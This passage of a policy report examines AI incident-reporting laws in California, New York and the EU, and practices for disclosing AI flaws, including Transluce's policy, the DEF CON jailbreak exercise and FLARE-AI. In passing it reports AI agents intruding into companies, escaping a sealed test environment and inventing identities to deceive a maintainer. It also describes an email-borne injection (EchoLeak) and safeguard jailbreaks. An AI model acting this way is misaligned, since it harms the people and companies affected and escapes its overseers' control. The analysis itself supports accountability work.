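SB 53 will almost always exclude psychological harm to one user. A delusion is not a bodily injury, and a single suicide is far below the threshold of 50 deaths. Many separate suicides would not obviously count as a single incident. The one possible exception is "loss of control", which requires only one death and which the law does not define. The phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes supervision than a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's rules, since the developer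 can still retrain the chatbot or switch it off. A lawyer could still argue that such a chatbot is out of control.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries, starting on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

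The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude many current models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than this to train. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its count. If Kaplan did too, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report incidents with those models but not require it. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

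New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to IRMI. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same threshold and the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the act gives individuals no right to sue.

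New York's original version was broader. It would have covered the theft of model weights, even without an injury, and a model acting without a user's request, if either event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The legislature replaced that version before it took effect. In April 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws.

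### Three events and who must report them

The table covers three cases. In the first, a criminal's email makes an AI office assistant send out customers' personal data, as the EchoLeak vulnerability could have allowed. In the second, an adult dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. In the third, an AI agent breaks into a real company during a test and copies personal data, but nobody is injured. The table assumes that each event happens where the law applies and that the models exceed the computing thresholds. It includes the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

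| Law | Data leak | Suicide | Intrusion by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Employer tells the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk | No report | Company that was entered tells the authority within 72 hours, with the same exception |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code's deadlines | Uncertain; developer tells the AI Office within 5 days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer tells the AI Office within 10 days if it suspects its model led to the death | Developer tells the AI Office within 5 days if the breach is serious and the duty covers the model |
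| SB 243 | No report | No individual report; yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | No report |
| SB 53 | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The GDPR gives the clearest answer for the data leak. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, among other things. Agent Liability EU contrasts the GDPR's explicit 72-hour reporting limit with the looser "without undue delay" in the AI Act. The employer decides how to use the data, so it normally has to report the breach, and the assistant's supplier has to inform the employer. The developer of the underlying model might never hear of the leak, which makes a report under Article 55 of the AI Act less likely.

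People whose data leaked can also claim compensation under the GDPR for non-material damage, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to set a minimum level of seriousness for such damage. Well-founded fear that a stranger will misuse a leaked file can therefore support a claim. Harm to health must be much more severe to count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

The developer would have to report the suicide promptly only in the EU, and only if it suspected a link. Californian officials might first learn of the death from the family or from a lawsuit. The family could sue under SB 243 if the operator had breached its duties and the breach had injured them, but they would face the same problem of causation as the Raines.

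The intrusion is a security breach for the company whose data the agent copied, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover it only if the damage is enormous or the agent deceived its own developer. In the British tests, Mythos 5 invented identities to mislead a software maintainer, not its developer. OpenAI's models arguably escaped control when they left their sealed test environment, but loss of control alone counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The European code mentions cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether Article 55 covers a research model that the developer has never offered in the EU.

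These deadlines start when a company learns of an event, so a company that does not check its records has longer to report. Anthropic had found its first three intrusions by 24 July 2026. If they had been reportable, New York's limit would have expired around 27 July and California's on 8 August, even though the earliest intrusion dated from April. The GDPR's 72-hour limit for the companies that Claude entered would not have started until they knew of the breach, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to tell those companies.

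## Disclosing harmful behaviour that is not a vulnerability

The reporting laws mostly bind companies, so an outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system usually has to decide whom to tell and when. For about 30 years, the standard practice in software security has been coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the supplier privately, allows a set period to fix the flaw and then publishes.

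Under Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which has a typical timetable, the security company gives a supplier 90 days to release a patch. If the patch arrives in time, the company publishes the details 30 days later, so that customers have a chance to install it first. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, has shorter targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch. The deadline matters as much as the secrecy, because a supplier that could postpone publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. Private notice also protects researchers by demonstrating good faith and helping them avoid legal conflicts (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

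The practice assumes that attackers would gain from early publication, that the supplier can fix the flaw, and that users cannot protect themselves until it is fixed. EchoLeak met the first two assumptions, since criminals could have copied the email and Microsoft could repair its own servers. The third was only roughly true, because an employer who knew about the flaw could have switched Copilot off. But criminals look out for such news, and many employers would have missed it. When these assumptions are false, waiting can do more harm than publishing.

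### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigates incidents involving them, has built these considerations into its own rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and pass a three-part test:

1. It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
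2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability generally meet Transluce's test. So does a "small minority" of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as those that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks because they work so broadly that someone could use them to get such help. Its test is stricter than the CVE definition in one respect, because it depends partly on whether a fix exists. But it covers some jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes from its CVE policy.

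Behavioural flaws are patterns that may undermine a system's reliability or trustworthiness, its users' wellbeing, the appropriateness of its answers or the validity of test results. Transluce's examples concern sycophancy, mental health, manipulation, deception, evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it), sexual grooming of minors, extremism and hate speech. Most of the problems with model behaviour and safeguards that Transluce assesses are behavioural flaws.

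Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. Transluce will then generally publish within 60 days if the system is publicly available, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

There is no such default for a behavioural flaw. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose it and whether to warn the developer before telling the public. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the problem is scientifically unsolved, whether the developer is likely to make the fix within a reasonable notice period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. Transluce notes that public knowledge may help consumers choose safer products without much helping malicious actors.

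The policy is meant to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Other parts of AEF-1 cover access to models, conflicts of interest and control over the findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write the standard, says it never accepts funding that depends on its results. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. Transluce is bound by the standard, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum.

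### A jailbreak and a delusion

Suppose a researcher at Transluce finds a prompt that makes a chatbot answer almost any question about biological weapons. Few people would dispute that this is undesirable, and an attacker could use the prompt immediately. The requirement for a fix is harder to meet, but Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak showed that a developer can block a reported technique even if it cannot rule out others.

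Transluce would tell the developer about the prompt and might also tell other companies, because it may work on their models too. Not telling the public protects people, because the potential victims of a biological weapon could do almost nothing with the news that the prompt exists, while an attacker could paste it into the chatbot.

If the developer had not fixed the problem after 60 days, Transluce would still have to decide how much to publish. It could announce that a safeguard had failed without publishing the prompt that got past it. It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for models with downloadable weights, since a developer cannot patch copies it does not control. It may also hold back some attack prompts to check later whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

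Now suppose the researcher finds that a chatbot endorses a simulated user's belief that their neighbours are poisoning them, and does so more firmly as the conversation goes on. This is clearly undesirable, though clinicians might disagree about exactly where sympathy becomes endorsement. It can harm someone without a malicious actor exploiting it, so it does not fit the second part of the test, and it may have no specific fix. Transluce would treat it as a behavioural flaw, and its list of such flaws includes mental health.

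The developer might reduce the tendency through further training but probably could not remove it within two months, and people would keep talking to the chatbot during that time. Someone with a delusion might not believe a warning about the chatbot, but a parent, partner or doctor might, and could ask that person what the chatbot had been saying. Other users could switch to a different product.

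Suppose the chatbot worsens the delusions of 20 people a day, and a public warning would spare one in ten of them. Keeping quiet for 60 days would then result in harm to 120 people whom a warning would have spared. Secrecy would be justified only if it prevented at least as much harm in some other way, and there are few attackers for it to stop. The developer can also learn about the problem from a published report, so informing them doesn't require secrecy.

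There is still some case for telling the developer privately a short time before publication. The developer might correct a mistake in the report, or quickly reverse a faulty release, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A few days would probably be enough for either. A longer delay makes more sense for a behavioural flaw that attackers could use. For example, a fraudster could copy a phrase that made a chatbot unusually good at manipulating people.

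### Flaws measured against a promise

Transluce's policy governs only Transluce, but in February 2024 Cattell and colleagues had proposed a process for everyone, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's stated purpose and limits. This definition covers psychological harm without requiring an attacker or a security breach, but it works only if the developer has written down what the system is for.

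Developers would do this in an extended model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. For example, the card for a malware detector might state that it wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten. A report of a single missed file would add nothing new, but a simple way to get any malicious file past the detector would be a flaw worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable even once, and Cattell and colleagues leave people to judge case by case when mistakes add up to a flaw.

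The reporter submits inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the inputs and outputs support the claim, then whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its stated intent. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer will not show the reporter. The panel matters because the developer is often the only party able to verify the problem and has an interest in denying it.

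A developer that promises little about its model would be accountable for less of its behaviour. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a Mistral base model, which they consider too incomplete for this process. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use of a general-purpose model within scope once enough people use it that way, even if the developer never intended it. They do not set a threshold, but emotional support would be a strong candidate for many chatbots.

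The process also answers the objection that reports about behaviour have no clear standard of proof. Suppose that, according to its card, a chatbot will endorse a scripted delusion in no more than one conversation in 1,000, and a researcher finds three endorsements in 300 independent conversations. If the card were accurate, three or more endorsements would occur at most about 0.4 per cent of the time. But if the researcher had run 3,000 conversations and submitted the 300 worst, three endorsements would be the number expected at the card's maximum rate. The panel would therefore need a record of every attempt, including those in which nothing went wrong.

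### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas tried out the idea on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. The organisers had deliberately written a model card with claims the model could not meet. A successful report had to give evidence of an important problem that contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

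Most participants tried to get past WildGuard, a separate model that was supposed to catch harmful requests and answers. Many submitted a single prompt that had worked. The judges rejected these reports at first, because one prompt proves that a failure is possible but not that it is systematic. They then introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a general failure. Participants submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated by both decisions, learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350.

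This experience supports the fear that open reporting will bring a flood of complaints. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. They saved time by rejecting weak reports early, and they recommend a reputation system that filters submissions by the sender's record of past reports. That may work for professional hackers, but a mother reporting what a chatbot told her son has no such record. Companies would need to exempt reports like hers from the filter or lose some of the most important ones.

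Some judgements remain subjective even under a stricter standard of evidence. The judges found that the harmfulness of an answer could depend on the user's state of mind, and that some material was illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. They could consult legal experts, and a company judging reports about delusions would need clinicians. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This seems too drastic for mental health, because refusing all such conversations would also turn away people the chatbot could help.

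One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, a use the card seemed to support, and that some of the advice was wrong or invented. The organisers then changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings.

That is plausible for lawyers, who have professional reasons to check a tool's limits, but a person having a psychotic episode is unlikely to consult a model card. The ISO/IEC guide ranks information for users last among its remedies for a similar reason. If developers could close a report about psychological harm by adding a disclaimer, the process might improve their documents without making users any safer.

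### Proposals and adoption since 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, went beyond a process for individual reports and proposed the institutions to support it. Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, on a Stanford website. The plan has four main parts.

The first is a standard report form that covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. When the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also include statistics on how often the bad answers appear.

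The plan would also give researchers a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules for research. Many companies' terms forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which may discourage people from looking for flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should also cover punitive account bans. Such bans could seriously hinder research on psychological harm, because a researcher who simulates a suicidal user for hundreds of messages might trigger the same safeguards as a real one.

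Developers would pay "flaw bounties" for safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security ones. Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected company and track what developers did about them. A flaw found in one model often exists in others, but according to Stanford HAI, researchers at the time tended either to email one developer, with no visible result, or to shame it on social media.

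In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and then built one that can send reports to many organisations at once. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

The FLARE-AI form has only six required fields and accepts any kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a person with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Someone reporting a user's worsening delusion might answer yes, no and no, while someone reporting an untested biological jailbreak might answer no, yes and no. The follow-up questions vary by case, so a bereaved family would not have to describe an attacker's methods.

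OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, along with MITRE and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Longpre and colleagues report that several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting to it, but this does not commit them to fixing the flaws reported. Longpre and colleagues have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI does only part of the proposed centre's work, because it does not store reports centrally and so cannot keep a public record of which flaws developers have fixed.

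Companies have adopted other parts unevenly. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, pays for reports of some flaws outside ordinary security, but few reports of delusion or dependence would qualify under its rules. NPR reports that in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Legal protection for researchers who have no agreement with a company has made less progress. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still listed loss of access and legal threats among the risks these researchers face, although its source was a 2024 paper.

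Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes a workshop at which Jonathan Spring, of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argued for integrating the handling of AI vulnerabilities with existing cybersecurity practice, and Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, said that finding them was very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for handling EchoLeak through established channels, which already have trained staff and the trust of suppliers. But a security team that received a report about a delusional user would have no patch to request and probably nobody qualified to assess the harm. FLARE-AI uses one form with several destinations, which avoids having to choose between security channels and separate arrangements for AI.

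### Private notice as a way to delay criticism

A company could also use private notice to postpone bad publicity. It might ask for more time, dispute the evidence, and release a new model before the report appears, so that the criticism seems out of date. Transluce's 60-day limit guards against this, but it covers only security vulnerabilities. If Transluce gives advance notice of a behavioural flaw, the policy mentions a "reasonable" period but sets no maximum, even though delay is hardest to justify for this class of flaw. Transluce could set a short default period, such as a week, and publish its reasons whenever it waited longer.

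Transluce also reserves the right to skip private notice for developers that retaliate against researchers or have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. That could apply to many companies, since Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors had no reporting channel. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it may withhold a finding to prevent clear harm, for example until a vulnerability is patched, but not to spare a company competitive harm.

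Confidentiality agreements can undo these protections. Transluce says it may sign one to get privileged access to a model, and accepts that this may prevent it from following its own policy. In that case, it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Signing may be worthwhile if the access reveals problems that nobody outside the company could otherwise find. But when an evaluator publishes nothing, users cannot tell whether it found nothing or is not allowed to publish what it found.

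An evaluator may also withhold findings even when no agreement requires it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Bak-Coleman adds in *Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who expects to need access to a developer's next model may be reluctant to disclose embarrassing findings about the current one.

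In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their pay not to depend on their findings. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, who should be free to explain where their conclusions differ. Having several evaluators partly answers Bak-Coleman's point about access, because a company would find it harder to hide a problem by dropping one critic, but it would not help if they all feared losing access.

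### The privacy of people who were harmed

A convincing report about delusion or self-harm may need a long transcript, because the chatbot's behaviour can change over hundreds of messages. Such a transcript might reveal a user's diagnosis, family quarrels and worst thoughts, and the user may be too ill to consent meaningfully to its release. Transluce's policy allows but does not require it to redact sensitive personal information found during an evaluation. Removing a name may not be enough, since relatives and colleagues could recognise the user from other details.

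FLARE-AI offers some protection by letting people create a report on their own computer without identifying themselves, download it and decide whether to send it to anyone. For child sexual abuse material, the form directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of the ordinary process, because possessing the evidence can be a crime even for someone trying to report it. These measures protect the person who files a report better than the person it describes, who may be somebody else. Once a family has sent a transcript to several companies and databases, it would be hard to take back.

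Researchers can often avoid publishing real conversations by reproducing the problem with a simulated user. They could take the general pattern from a real case, write a new script around a different belief and run it many times. This would protect the original user and give the developer the failure rates that Cattell and colleagues want. It would not prove that the chatbot harmed the original user, but a developer can correct a dangerous pattern of replies without that proof.

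Companies can also cite privacy as a reason to keep embarrassing conversations secret. According to OpenAI, Adam Raine's family wanted only part of his transcripts kept sealed. When a user has died, the family may have a stronger claim than the company to decide how much of the conversation others should read.
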